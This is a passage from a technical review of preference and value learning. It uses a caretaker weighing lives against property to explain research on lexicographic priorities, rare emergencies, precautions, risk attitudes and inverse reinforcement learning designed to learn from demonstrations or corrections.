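A shop often knows what its customers bought but not what else they considered. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) asked how well a learner can infer a preference ordering from purchases alone. They assume that people are more likely to choose an item the higher they rank it. With yes-or-no attributes, the best-fitting ordering then puts the attribute with the most lopsided choices first. If 95% of the doors the caretaker buys are fireproof and 70% are soundproof, the learner ranks fire safety above quiet.

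For attributes with at most d values each, they prove that

(ln d + ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)) × (d(d + 1))²/(2ε²)

chosen items are enough, where n is the number of attributes. With yes-or-no attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 11,000 items for ten attributes and 19,000 for a thousand. The number grows so slowly because the learner estimates the popularity of each attribute separately, and a single list of purchases serves for all of them.

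In this formula, ε measures how far the learned ordering misplaces the chosen items on average, as a share of all possible items. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 possible items, and even a completely wrong order for the last six attributes moves no item by more than 63 places, or about 6%. The learner could therefore meet a 10% target while knowing the order of only the top four attributes.

The assumption about choice is also strong for a value learner. If the caretaker's supplier stocked only fireproof doors, every purchase would be fireproof, and the learner would put fire safety first whatever the caretaker cared about. The learner cannot tell from the chosen items alone whether the caretaker gave anything up to get them.

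### Ordered rewards with thresholds

Methods for several objectives often assume a weighted sum from the start, so they cannot express a strict priority. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) makes this assumption. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) instead fits several rewards in order of priority. Its method learns what each reward consists of together with their order, so it does not need a list of attributes to rank.

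Since options almost never tie exactly on the first reward, Hüyük and colleagues give each reward a threshold, τ, below which the person treats a difference as negligible. The probability that option x is significantly better than option y on reward i is

1/(1 + exp(−βᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − τᵢ))),

where βᵢ plays the same role as β in the usual noisy formula. Swapping x and y gives the probability that y is significantly better, and whatever probability remains is the chance that the difference doesn't matter. With two rewards, the probability that the person prefers x is then

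P(x better on reward 1) + P(no significant difference on reward 1) × P(x better on reward 2).

For example, suppose reward 1 is expected lives saved, with β₁ = 500 and a threshold of 0.01 lives, and reward 2 is property. In the fire the trips differ by 0.5 lives, far above the threshold, so the caretaker goes upstairs almost every time, whatever the archive is worth. On an ordinary day the caretaker chooses between checking an alarm, which saves 0.002 lives in expectation, and moving £50,000 of equipment away from a leak. The difference in lives is below the threshold, so the choice depends on property, and the model gives a 98% chance that the caretaker moves the equipment.

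To fit the model, a computer starts with rough guesses for the rewards and thresholds and calculates how probable they make the observed preferences. It then adjusts all the guesses in small steps to make those preferences more probable, until it can no longer improve the fit. Different orders of priority are different settings of the same numbers, so the search covers them too.

Thresholds can produce a pattern that finite data might reveal. Suppose that the caretaker chooses between three jobs, with the same threshold of 0.01 lives:

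| Job | Expected lives saved | Property saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | £100,000 |
| B | 0.006 | £50,000 |
| C | 0.012 | £0 |

The caretaker usually prefers A to B and B to C, because the differences in lives are below the threshold and property decides. But C saves 0.012 more lives than A, which is above the threshold, so the caretaker usually prefers C to A. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar example and show that no single reward can explain it, since A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. An exact lexicographic ordering can't explain it either. If a person repeatedly showed this cycle, that would be evidence for a threshold and against both a fixed exchange rate and a strict priority that covers even the smallest risks.

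Hüyük and colleagues first tested the method on simulated cancer treatment. Treatment shrank the tumour but reduced the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated expert aimed first to keep the average count above five, and only then to make the tumour as small as possible. The data were 1,000 courses of treatment, each 20 steps long, and the expert's preferences between 1,000 pairs of them. On 1,000 new pairs, the ordered model predicted 92.4% of preferences correctly, with an error range of 2.7 percentage points over five runs. A single reward fitted to the same comparisons reached 89.1%, and one inferred from the treatments alone reached 88.1%.

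This test suits the method because all blood counts above five count as equally good, so the second priority often decides the preference. Even so, the single reward scored only about three points lower. When the researchers generated the preferences from a single weighted sum instead, the two methods scored 96.9% and 97.0%. Allowing for an ordering barely affected accuracy when none existed, but a learner with 1,000 comparisons would have to tell the two cases apart from a small difference in accuracy.

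In another simulation, the person had ten ordered rewards and the learner saw 10,000 comparisons. Predictions stopped improving once the model had seven rewards, because the last three affected so few choices that noise in the data hid them.

The second healthcare experiment used real records of liver transplants in the United States. For 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019, Hüyük and colleagues estimated need from how long the patient would survive without a transplant and benefit from how many days a particular organ would add. Each time a patient received an organ, the researchers recorded a preference for that patient over everyone else waiting. This gave 2,450,718 preferences from 3,942 organs.

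A single reward fitted to these data traded one day of need against about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the amounts. The ordered model put need first. According to Hüyük and colleagues, when two patients' needs differed by more than 65 days, no difference in benefit could outweigh the difference in need.

The fitted numbers are slightly less strict than that. The model's first reward is 0.0139 times need plus 0.0001 times benefit, with a threshold of 0.8944. At these rounded weights, a patient whose need is 100 days less urgent can still come first if the organ would add about 5,000 more days of life, or nearly 14 years. A method designed to find strict priorities thus gave need a very large weight relative to benefit. The difference may not matter in practice if benefits rarely differ by so much.

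The number of preferences also overstates the evidence, because each organ contributed about 620 of them on average, all from one allocation. Hüyük and colleagues note that the American system first offered organs according to how sick patients were, and clinicians then considered the benefit when deciding whether to accept an offer. The priority for need probably reflects this written procedure, so it does not show that any clinician holds a strict priority for need.

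### Finding the best option when the ordering is given

Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, study a different problem with a similar name. Their learner tries options repeatedly, sees a noisy score for each objective and has to find the best option. It already knows whether the objectives form a lexicographic ordering, and in what order, so it learns only how well each option performs. In the caretaker example, it would learn which of two alarm systems is better, given that lives come first.

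If the learner has no other information about two options, the number of trials it needs to compare them depends only on the gap between their average scores on the first objective. For 95% confidence, the lower bound is about 21 trials on average when the gap is one standard deviation of the noise, and about 2,100 when the gap is a tenth as large. The bound excludes exact ties, because no finite number of noisy trials can confirm one. Even a learner that knew the priority ordering perfectly could therefore never be sure that two options tied on the first objective and that it should move on to property.

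More objectives make the task easier if the learner knows that they all favour the same option. With ten objectives and equal gaps, evidence from all ten adds up and the bound is ten times lower. Xue and colleagues' learner gains most in these situations, but a value learner gains nothing, because the person's choice reveals nothing about the order of the objectives.

### Whether people hold strict priorities

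If many people do put lives strictly first, designers could build in that assumption and need fewer observations. Governments instead give lives a large but finite weight against money when they decide how much to spend on safety. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million, cutting a person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $142.

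The department adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes, which makes sense for an exchange rate but not for a strict priority. But the figure is a national average, so it could hide a minority who would refuse any trade. It also concerns small risks to people nobody can name in advance, and the caretaker may feel differently about a resident asleep upstairs.

Surveys of individual choices often seem to show strict priorities. In *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) analysed three Norwegian surveys in which more than 2,000 travellers chose between pairs of trips that differed in price, travel time and other features. In each set of six or nine choices, 21% to 41% of people always chose the trip that was best on the same feature, most often price or travel time.

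Killi and colleagues argue that most of these people did not have strict priorities. The trips usually differed from the person's normal journey by at most 25%, so the differences were too small to change some people's minds. In one example, a driver could choose between a 33-minute trip costing €1.80 and a 27-minute trip costing €2.26. If we ignore a difference in the traffic information on offer, choosing the faster trip shows only that the driver values time at more than €4.60 an hour. The caretaker's £1 million raises the same problem with much larger stakes.

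Other answers support their explanation. In the survey of car commuters, 77% of the lexicographic answers came from people who had already called the range of that feature "very important", compared with 42% among those who made trade-offs. Only 36% of those who answered lexicographically said that a single feature had decided their choices. People with higher incomes were also more likely to choose the fastest trip every time, as you would expect if they simply valued their time more. Killi and colleagues don't rule out that some people were simplifying a tedious task.

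*Establishing the relevance of noncompensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* reached a similar conclusion from a Dutch survey. Weighted sums, adjusted for people's stronger reaction to losses than to gains, could explain most choices, while none of the alternatives, including lexicographic rules, explained more than a marginal share. People may treat safety differently from travel time. Killi and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Cantillo and Ortúzar in which people seemed to reject routes that failed a minimum standard, mainly for accidents, and then trade time against tolls among the remaining routes.

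People may also dislike the act of trading lives for money, even if they have an exchange rate. Research in moral psychology calls a trade-off taboo when it is between things from different spheres of life, such as friendship and money. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, draw on this research and model the aversion as a penalty added to an ordinary weighted sum. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, tested a model of the same kind on health decisions that traded lives against money.

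A penalty can look like a strict priority when the stakes are small. Suppose the caretaker values a life at £1 million and also attaches a penalty equivalent to £300,000 to any choice that sacrifices lives for property. The table shows how much property it would take to outweigh both.

| Expected lives lost | Their value at £1 million per life | Property needed to accept the loss | Apparent exchange rate per life |
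|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | £1,000 | £301,000 | £301 million |
| 0.01 | £10,000 | £310,000 | £31 million |
| 0.5 | £500,000 | £800,000 | £1.6 million |
| 1 | £1 million | £1.3 million | £1.3 million |

A learner that observed only choices about small risks would see the caretaker turn down almost every such trade, and might infer a strict priority or a rate of around £300 million per life. The caretaker would in fact save a £900,000 archive rather than take an even chance of saving the resident, but either inference would lead the learner to predict the opposite.

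Aversion to taboo trade-offs can also prevent a learner from combining exchange rates. *A Taboo Trade Off model for Discrete Choice Analysis* allows for a person who will trade travel time against injuries, and injuries against deaths, but hesitates to trade travel time against deaths. Multiplying the first two rates would give a rate for time against deaths, but that rate would not predict this person's direct choices between the two.

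## Rare emergencies and everyday precautions as evidence

The caretaker's priority on lives shows most directly in conflicts between lives and other priorities, whether the caretaker puts lives strictly first or just gives them a large weight. Several of the guarantees for demonstrations and purchases allow a learner to get all of these conflicts wrong. If conflicts make up one case in 1,000, that learner can still be 99.9% accurate.

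The designers' error target therefore has to be well below the conflict rate. To be sure that the learner gets no more than a tenth of conflicts wrong, they have to limit its overall error to 1 in 10,000. The learner would have to predict about 30,000 random cases in a row correctly before they could be 95% confident that it met this target. If they tested it only on conflicts, 29 correct predictions in a row would give them the same confidence that it got fewer than a tenth of conflicts wrong.

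Ordinary mistakes make the problem harder to see. If the caretaker unpredictably skips 2% of routine tasks, a learner with the right ordering is about 98% accurate and one with the wrong ordering about 97.9%. The designers would need to score each learner on about 150,000 random cases to distinguish that difference from chance at the usual 95% level. Scoring conflicts separately avoids this, if they have enough conflicts to score.

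### Oversampling and reweighting rare cases

Designers can also give conflicts more influence during training. Oversampling adds more conflicts to the data, either by collecting new ones or by copying existing ones. Reweighting multiplies the penalty for each mistake in a conflict without changing the data. For most learners, including 1,000 copies of a fire example has the same effect as giving that example a weight of 1,000.

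Neither copying nor reweighting adds information. A Bayesian learner that counted one trip 1,000 times would make the same error as one that counted each step of a rescue as a separate conflict. If the caretaker had gone to the basement by mistake, the learner would become practically certain of the wrong ordering. Reweighting also makes averages less reliable. If 10,000 observations include ten conflicts weighted 1,000 times as heavily as the rest, a standard formula from survey statistics, (Σw)²/Σw², shows that the weighted average is only about as reliable as an average over 40 unweighted observations.

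Collecting new conflicts adds information but distorts the learner's estimates of how often things happen. If half the cases in the data are fires, the learner may prepare as if a fire happened every other day. The designers can correct these estimates by weighting each case by the true share of its type divided by that type's share in the data. The weight is 0.002 for a fire and about 2 for anything else. The designers shouldn't use the same weights to learn the ordering of priorities, because the fires would then count for almost nothing again.

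Selecting conflicts by what the person did is more dangerous. Suppose many caretakers share the same priorities, with β = 0.01 as before, and go upstairs in 60% of fires that threaten a £200,000 archive. Under the noisily rational formula, they value a life at about £480,000. If newspapers report every trip upstairs but only one in five trips to the basement, a learner that relies on newspapers will see caretakers go upstairs in 88% of fires and put the value of a life at about £800,000. Including every fire avoids this bias.

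### Evidence from real emergencies

Designers can't create real emergencies to get more data. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) point out that researchers cannot ask demonstrators to risk hurting themselves or damaging a robot, and suggest that people demonstrate states close to danger instead, such as a position near an obstacle. In their experiments with simulated racing cars and drones, a computer generated 1,024 such states, and the learner trained to avoid them. Collision rates fell from 0.58 to 0.49 on an easier racing course, from 1.00 to 0.80 on a harder one and from 0.61 to 0.31 for the drone, although the drone's results varied widely. This training teaches a learner what to avoid, but not how much the demonstrator would give up to avoid it.

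Observed emergencies are a biased sample because precautions prevent others. Suppose half of all caretakers put lives first, and their extra precautions cut the number of dangerous fires in their buildings to a third. Caretakers who put property first will then have three-quarters of the recorded fires. A fire therefore lowers the odds that a caretaker puts lives first from even to 1 to 3. If the caretaker then goes upstairs, with an error share of 0.1, the odds rise to only 3 to 1, instead of the 9 to 1 they would reach from even odds.

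A caretaker in a smoky hallway also has little time to think. If haste raised the caretaker's error rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the learner would need to observe about four times as many fires. The learner's mistakes about what the caretaker could do are worse, since observing more fires may not correct them. If smoke blocks the stairs, the caretaker may go to the basement because it is the only open route. A learner that assumes both routes were open will count the trip as evidence that the caretaker puts property first.

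### Hypothetical emergencies

Asking people about imaginary emergencies is safe and cheap, so researchers can ask many questions. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people chose between outcomes of unavoidable accidents involving a self-driving car. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions, or about 17 each. They strongly preferred to spare more lives and younger people, and weakly preferred to spare women. The scenarios varied nine factors, including whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, but not damage to property.

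If the decisions were independent, a percentage based on all of them would have a standard error of less than 0.01 percentage points. The standard error doesn't measure any difference between what people click on and what they would do.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, measured this gap with real mice. In a laboratory, 192 students each saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with a single mouse and one with five. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students did not know that. Another 83 students read a description of the choice and answered whether they would press the button.

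Students who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone. One to two weeks before the laboratory session, the 192 students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several. Their ratings did not predict who would press the button, but they did predict some of the students' thoughts and feelings about the decision.

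The study could have missed a weak link. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that 200 participants would give them a 75–95% chance of detecting an effect that multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 1.68. But a learner would gain little from a link that weak compared with a single trip upstairs in a real fire, which multiplies the learner's odds by 9.

A more serious limitation is that the ten dilemmas were about people and the real choice was about mice, and the students may have thought about the two quite differently. In a critical commentary, Bialek (2019) rejects the idea that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. Another commentary, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* by Colman, Gold and Pulford, points out that earlier studies had already compared hypothetical and real choices.

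One of the earlier experiments is closer to a conflict between lives and property. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues compared real and hypothetical choices about harming someone for money. According to Bostyn and colleagues, people were more willing to cause harm for profit when the choice was real. A learner that relied on the hypothetical answers would therefore overestimate how much money people would give up to avoid hurting someone.

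*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, describes as "rather mixed" the evidence that answers to such dilemmas predict behaviour. It adds that many studies used only one answer and one action per person. This can hide a real connection. If an answer and an action each independently went against the person's ordering 30% of the time, they would agree in only 58% of cases, even though both were based on the same ordering. Bostyn and colleagues reduced this problem for the answers by using ten dilemmas, but they still observed only one action from each student.

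An answer may also not come from the principle it seems to express. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) consider a dilemma in which half the participants would sacrifice one person to save five and half would not. Researchers often infer that half reasoned from consequences and half from a rule against killing. The same split would appear if everyone answered at random, or followed one principle and made mistakes half the time.

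If 30% of people would act against the ordering their answers express, the learner's odds about what the caretaker would do in a fire can't rise above 7 to 3, however many questions the caretaker answers. To do better, researchers would have to find out who acts on their answers, perhaps by using harms small enough to stage for real. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014) reports that people's answers to trolley dilemmas followed the usual pattern when the harm was a lost job, lost income or damaged property instead of a death.

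### How precautions reveal the stakes

Precautions are far more common than emergencies, and they can reveal what someone is afraid of losing even if nothing ever goes wrong. A precaution that the caretaker either takes or skips gives only one limit on the stakes, a minimum if they take it or a maximum if they skip it. When the caretaker can choose how much care to take, the amount gives both limits, because they chose to do that much and no more.

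Suppose an unchecked boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a resident. Each check halves the remaining chance and costs £5 of the caretaker's time. After c checks the remaining chance is 1/(1,000 × 2ᶜ), and the last check removed exactly that much risk. Another check would remove half as much. If the caretaker values a life at V and makes no mistakes, the last check must have been worth at least £5 and the next one at most £5, so

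£5,000 × 2ᶜ ≤ V ≤ £5,000 × 2ᶜ⁺¹.

A caretaker who stops after three checks values a life at between £40,000 and £80,000, and one who stops after seven at between £640,000 and £1.28 million. A learner can therefore estimate this value to within a factor of two from a single visit to the boiler, provided it knows what each check costs and how much safer it makes the boiler. If each check took £10 worth of the caretaker's time, the same seven checks would imply twice the value.

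An explosion would probably damage the building too, so the number of checks gives only the combined value of the resident's life and the property. Checks on a similar boiler in an empty building can separate the two. If the caretaker checks that boiler three times, the property is worth between £40,000 and £80,000. Subtracting this from the total implied by seven checks in the occupied building puts the value of the resident's life between £560,000 and £1.24 million.

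### The cliff experiment

Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, tested whether a learner could use experts' care as evidence. Their inspiration came partly from young animals, which can learn to fear a predator by watching a parent's reaction, without seeing an attack.

In their simulation, a player crosses a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns a medium reward, falling off the cliff brings a very large penalty, and either ends the game. Every move also carries a small penalty. In the version with care, the player chooses a direction and one of 14 levels of care for each move. At level c, the move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ. Otherwise, the player may slip in a random direction. The penalty for a move rises linearly with c, so each extra level adds the same amount to the penalty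 and halves the chance of a slip, as with the boiler.

For comparison, Hanslope and Aitchison first ran an existing method on a version of the game without slips or levels of care. This method provably recovers the true reward with unlimited data. After 10,000 games, it had found both the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling.

This method's noisily rational formula explains why. A player who can't slip falls only by choosing to step off the edge, and the probability of that is roughly exp(−βL), where L is the penalty. If β is 0.1, the player steps off about once in 22,000 chances when the penalty is 100 and once in 485 million when it is 200. Doubling the penalty squares the number of observations a learner needs to see a fall. After 10,000 games without one, the learner can't tell whether the penalty is 200 or 1,000. If the player can choose a level of care,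 doubling the penalty raises the best level by about one, which the learner can see in a single move.

Hanslope and Aitchison's learner captured the severity of the penalty from 100 simulated games when care was included. A person then played ten games on a keyboard, where taking more care meant holding the arrow keys down for longer and losing more points. A second learner, designed for imperfect play, also captured the severity, but the rewards it inferred varied considerably.

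| | Without care | With care, simulated | With care, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Player | Noisy computer agent | Computer agent that always plays optimally | One of the authors |
| Moves | Always go as chosen | May slip, less often with more care | May slip, less often with more care |
| Learning method | Noisily rational model | Widest margin, with rewards capped at 1,000 | Smallest loss, allowing for imperfect play |
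| Inferred penalty | Far too small | Severe | Severe, but variable |

The experiment doesn't show that care reduces the number of games needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000, because too many other things changed. The possibility of slipping may have helped even without a choice of care, since a player who might slip has a reason to stay away from the edge, and their distance from it is evidence about the penalty. A fairer comparison would include players who can slip but can't choose how careful to be.

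The cap on rewards may also account for some of the severity the first learner found, rather than the player's care. That learner uses a version of Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule, which tends to favour large numbers. Hanslope and Aitchison report results for only one cap. Finding the same penalty with a cap of 10,000 would be much stronger evidence for their explanation.

The human result comes from a single player who understood the game and knew the best strategy. The game also displayed or recorded the level of care directly for both learners, whereas a learner watching a caretaker would have to infer it. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that future learners could infer care from people's speed. But someone might also move slowly because they are tired, and Hanslope and Aitchison's learner treats the cost of care as known. The experiment is good evidence that care carries information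 about severe outcomes, but its game counts are a poor guide to how many observations a real learner would need.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

People also reveal their priorities when they have to act before they know the facts. Suppose the caretaker smells smoke and must decide whether to set off the sprinklers, which will ruin £10,000 of property whether or not there is a fire. If there is a fire and the caretaker does nothing, one resident will die. If the chance of a fire is q and the caretaker values a life at V, setting off the sprinklers is worthwhile when q × V is at least £10,000. A caretaker who values a life at £1 million sets them off at a chance of 1% or more, and one who values a life at £100,000 waits until the chance is at least 10%.

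If both caretakers could see whether there was a fire, they would always make the same choice. They act differently only when the chance of fire is between 1% and 10%. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study decisions of this kind. Their examples include an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack and a government deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who has symptoms but no test result. In each case the decision maker can act needlessly or fail to act when necessary, and the lowest probability at which they act shows how they weigh one error against the other.

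Laidlaw and Russell call this threshold c. They prove that

m = ln(2/δ)/(p_c ε)

decisions are enough to find it to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if the person always makes the best decision. Here p_c measures how densely cases cluster around the threshold. The learner needs to see one case just below c, within ε, and one just above it. Each observation has a chance of at least p_c ε of landing in either range, so the chance that m observations all miss a given range is at most exp(−p_c ε m). Limiting this to δ/2 for each range gives the formula.

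Suppose the caretaker's threshold is 1% and the learner wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. That would put the value of a life between about £670,000 and £2 million. If the chance of a fire is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across incidents, 738 incidents are enough. If most smoke comes from burnt toast, so that the chance is spread evenly between 0 and 10%, 74 are enough. At one incident a week, observing 74 would take about 17 months, and no fire would have to break out.

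They also prove that for some problems every method needs at least ln(1/(2δ))/(8p_c ε) decisions, which is 58 in the first case and six in the second. If the right decision is always obvious, p_c is zero near the threshold and no number of observations is enough. Any method will then misjudge some threshold by at least ε at least half the time.

Laidlaw and Russell warn that predicting decisions accurately doesn't guarantee a good estimate of c, because cases near the threshold may be rare.

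The bound grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the allowed error only doubles the number of decisions needed. It grows more slowly than the usual 1/ε² because it assumes the person never errs at random, and this assumption matters most for cases near the threshold. With β = 0.01, the first caretaker would set off the sprinklers 51% of the time when the chance of a fire was 1.5% and 49% of the time when it was 0.5%. A learner would need far more than 74 incidents to find a threshold from such noisy choices.

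Laidlaw and Russell consider random noise unrealistic in such cases, since doctors do not randomly refuse to treat patients who are clearly having heart attacks. They allow for people who ignore some of the evidence, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows which evidence the doctor uses, the same bound applies. If it must also infer this, the bound grows in proportion to 1/ε² when ε is small and depends on how many ways of using the evidence are possible.

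Laidlaw and Russell's analysis also requires the learner to know how likely a fire was, given what the caretaker could see and smell. It assumes that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, though Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not do this.

### Caution without a high priority

Someone can be very cautious without placing a high value on what they protect. Suppose one caretaker values a life at £1 million and judges risks accurately, while another values a life at £500,000 but treats small risks as if they were twice as likely. Both will pay up to £1,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, so their precautions look the same. But only the first would give up £700,000 of property to prevent a certain death.

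Risk-sensitive IRL is designed to infer how people respond to risk as well as what they value. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues asked ten people in a driving simulator to follow a car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The learner trained on one minute of each person's driving and then predicted another minute.

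The model assumes that a driver has a range of probabilities in mind for each manoeuvre and prepares for the worst combination. One driver stayed about six car lengths behind. The model fitted this behaviour by assigning braking a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. It predicted the distance between the cars about 22% better than a model in which the driver judged risks accurately and cared only about average costs. For a driver who seemed neutral towards risk, the improvement was under 3%.

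The two models inferred similar weights for most of the cautious driver's priorities, although the weight on staying behind the other car rose from 0.05 to 0.09. Singh and colleagues conclude that changing the weights alone could not account for this person's driving. If a caretaker exaggerated the danger from the boiler as much as this driver seemed to exaggerate the chance of braking, a learner that assumed the caretaker judged the danger accurately would overestimate the value of a life by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8.

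The experiment could not show whether the driver disliked risk or misjudged it, because the participants were never told the probabilities. A learner acting for someone should perhaps respect a dislike of risk but should not copy a false belief. Singh and colleagues also suspect that their model fitted one minute of driving too closely, which would explain some of its worst predictions.

Learning an expert's costs and attitude to risk together probably takes more data than learning the attitude to risk alone. In simulations with a perfectly consistent expert, Singh and colleagues needed about 20 demonstrations to learn the attitude to risk when they already knew the costs. When they had to infer the costs too, they used 200. These were artificial problems with only three possible disturbances, so the numbers may not carry over to people.

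Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two by applying a utility function to the total reward. For a person who dislikes risk, each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. The model can also represent people whose choices change as their winnings grow. For example, someone with nothing might take a certain €50 over a gamble that could pay €150 or nothing, but take the gamble once they had €1,000. In a small test, 10 of 15 participants made choices that depended on what they had already earned, a pattern that standard IRL models cannot represent.

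Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility function, which represents attitude to risk, doesn't affect the best behaviour when outcomes are certain. Choices with certain outcomes could therefore reveal the reward, and risky choices could then reveal the attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli solve only the second problem, assuming that the learner already knows the reward. Even then, behaviour in one environment can fit two attitudes to risk that lead to completely different behaviour in another. Knowing the best behaviour in every possible environment would identify the attitude exactly. Ignoring logarithms, the number of demonstrations per environment that their method needs to test one candidate attitude grows in proportion to N²H²/ε², where N is the number of environments and H is the number of steps in each demonstration.

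Uncertain rewards create a similar ambiguity. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) point out in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards with the same average can look identical to a method that uses only averages, even if one occasionally brings disaster. Their method learns the whole distribution of rewards, but the designers choose in advance how it treats risk.

Choices between a certain death and a certain loss of property are even rarer than fires, which makes them hard for the caretaker's learner to observe. Designers could ask about such choices instead. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) uses questions to choose among a finite list of possible attitudes to risk, and *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a finite set of questions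 can distinguish such attitudes. But answers to questions about deaths are again hypothetical.

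## Learners that choose their tasks and questions

Suppose a learner knows only that the caretaker values a life at between £1 and £1 billion, and wants a range whose top is no more than twice its bottom. It starts by asking whether the caretaker would let £31,600 of property burn to save one person for certain. That sum is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the value by equal amounts. If the caretaker values a life at £1 million and makes no errors, the search goes like this:

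| Property at stake | The caretaker saves | Remaining range for the value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| £31,600 | The person | £31,600 to £1 billion |
| £5.62 million | The property | £31,600 to £5.62 million |
| £422,000 | The person | £422,000 to £5.62 million |
| £1.54 million | The property | £422,000 to £1.54 million |
| £806,000 | The person | £806,000 to £1.54 million |

Five questions are enough because the original range spans about 30 doublings and each answer halves that number, leaving about one. A learner that saw random conflicts, with stakes spread evenly over the same scale, would need about 60 of them to narrow the range that much on average. Narrowing the value to within 1% would take 12 chosen questions or about 4,200 random conflicts.

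Answers about imaginary deaths may not match what the caretaker would do, but a learner can also choose which tasks a person performs.

### A learner that designs the tasks

In their work on repeated IRL, Amin and colleagues divide the reward in each task into two parts. One part belongs to the person and stays the same in every task. The other is specific to the task, and the learner knows it. In their self-driving car example, the task might reward the car for parallel parking, while the person also cares about not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The person always does whatever maximises the sum of the two rewards.

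They first let the learner design the tasks. Each task has a reference state with a reward of zero, which the person can never leave. In every other state s, the person can either stay there forever or move to the reference state. Staying is worthwhile only if

θ(s) + R(s) ≥ 0,

where θ(s) is the person's own reward for being in that state and R(s) is the task's reward. The person's choice therefore shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s), and the learner sets the next R(s) at the middle of the range that remains. For the caretaker, s might be a simulated building in which the resident is safe and the archive has burned, and R(s) a known payment or charge for staying in it.

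If every θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, and ten are enough for 0.001. The number needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. It doesn't depend on the number of states, because one demonstration reveals what the person would do in all of them. But with 1,000 states, each demonstration contains 999 separate choices, so a learner that saw one choice at a time would need about 7,000 observations to reach an accuracy of 0.01.

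The learner knows the task's reward R(s) exactly and measures the person's rewards against it, so it finds out how large those rewards are as well as how they compare with each other. Amin and Singh's earlier paper shows that a slightly more complicated version works even if the task's reward is always zero and the learner changes only the environment.

### A learner that the person corrects

In the other version, the learner does not choose the tasks, and an adversary may choose them. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the person's total reward under that policy is more than ε below what the best policy would give, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, with every weight between −1 and 1.

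Amin and colleagues have the learner keep track of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every set of weights still possible. The learner acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid, c, were the person's true weights, w. When the person corrects it, the learner compares the average discounted features of the person's policy, μ*, with those of its own, μ. The person's policy is better by more than ε under w, but no better under c. Subtracting one inequality from the other removes the task's reward and leaves

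(w − c) · (μ* − μ) > ε.

The true weights must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the half of the ellipsoid on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

The number of mistakes has a limit because the ellipsoid shrinks with every mistake but can't shrink forever:

- At the start, the smallest ellipsoid around all the allowed weights is a sphere of radius √d.
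- Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))).
- The learner never discards weights that are within ε/2 of the true ones on every feature, so the volume never falls below that of a sphere of radius ε/4. This step requires the absolute values in μ to add up to at most 1.

The volumes of the two spheres differ by a factor of (4√d/ε)ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives a limit of

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

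mistakes. For ten features and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 1,570. For two features it is only 76. Making ε ten times smaller adds about 510 mistakes to the limit for ten features.

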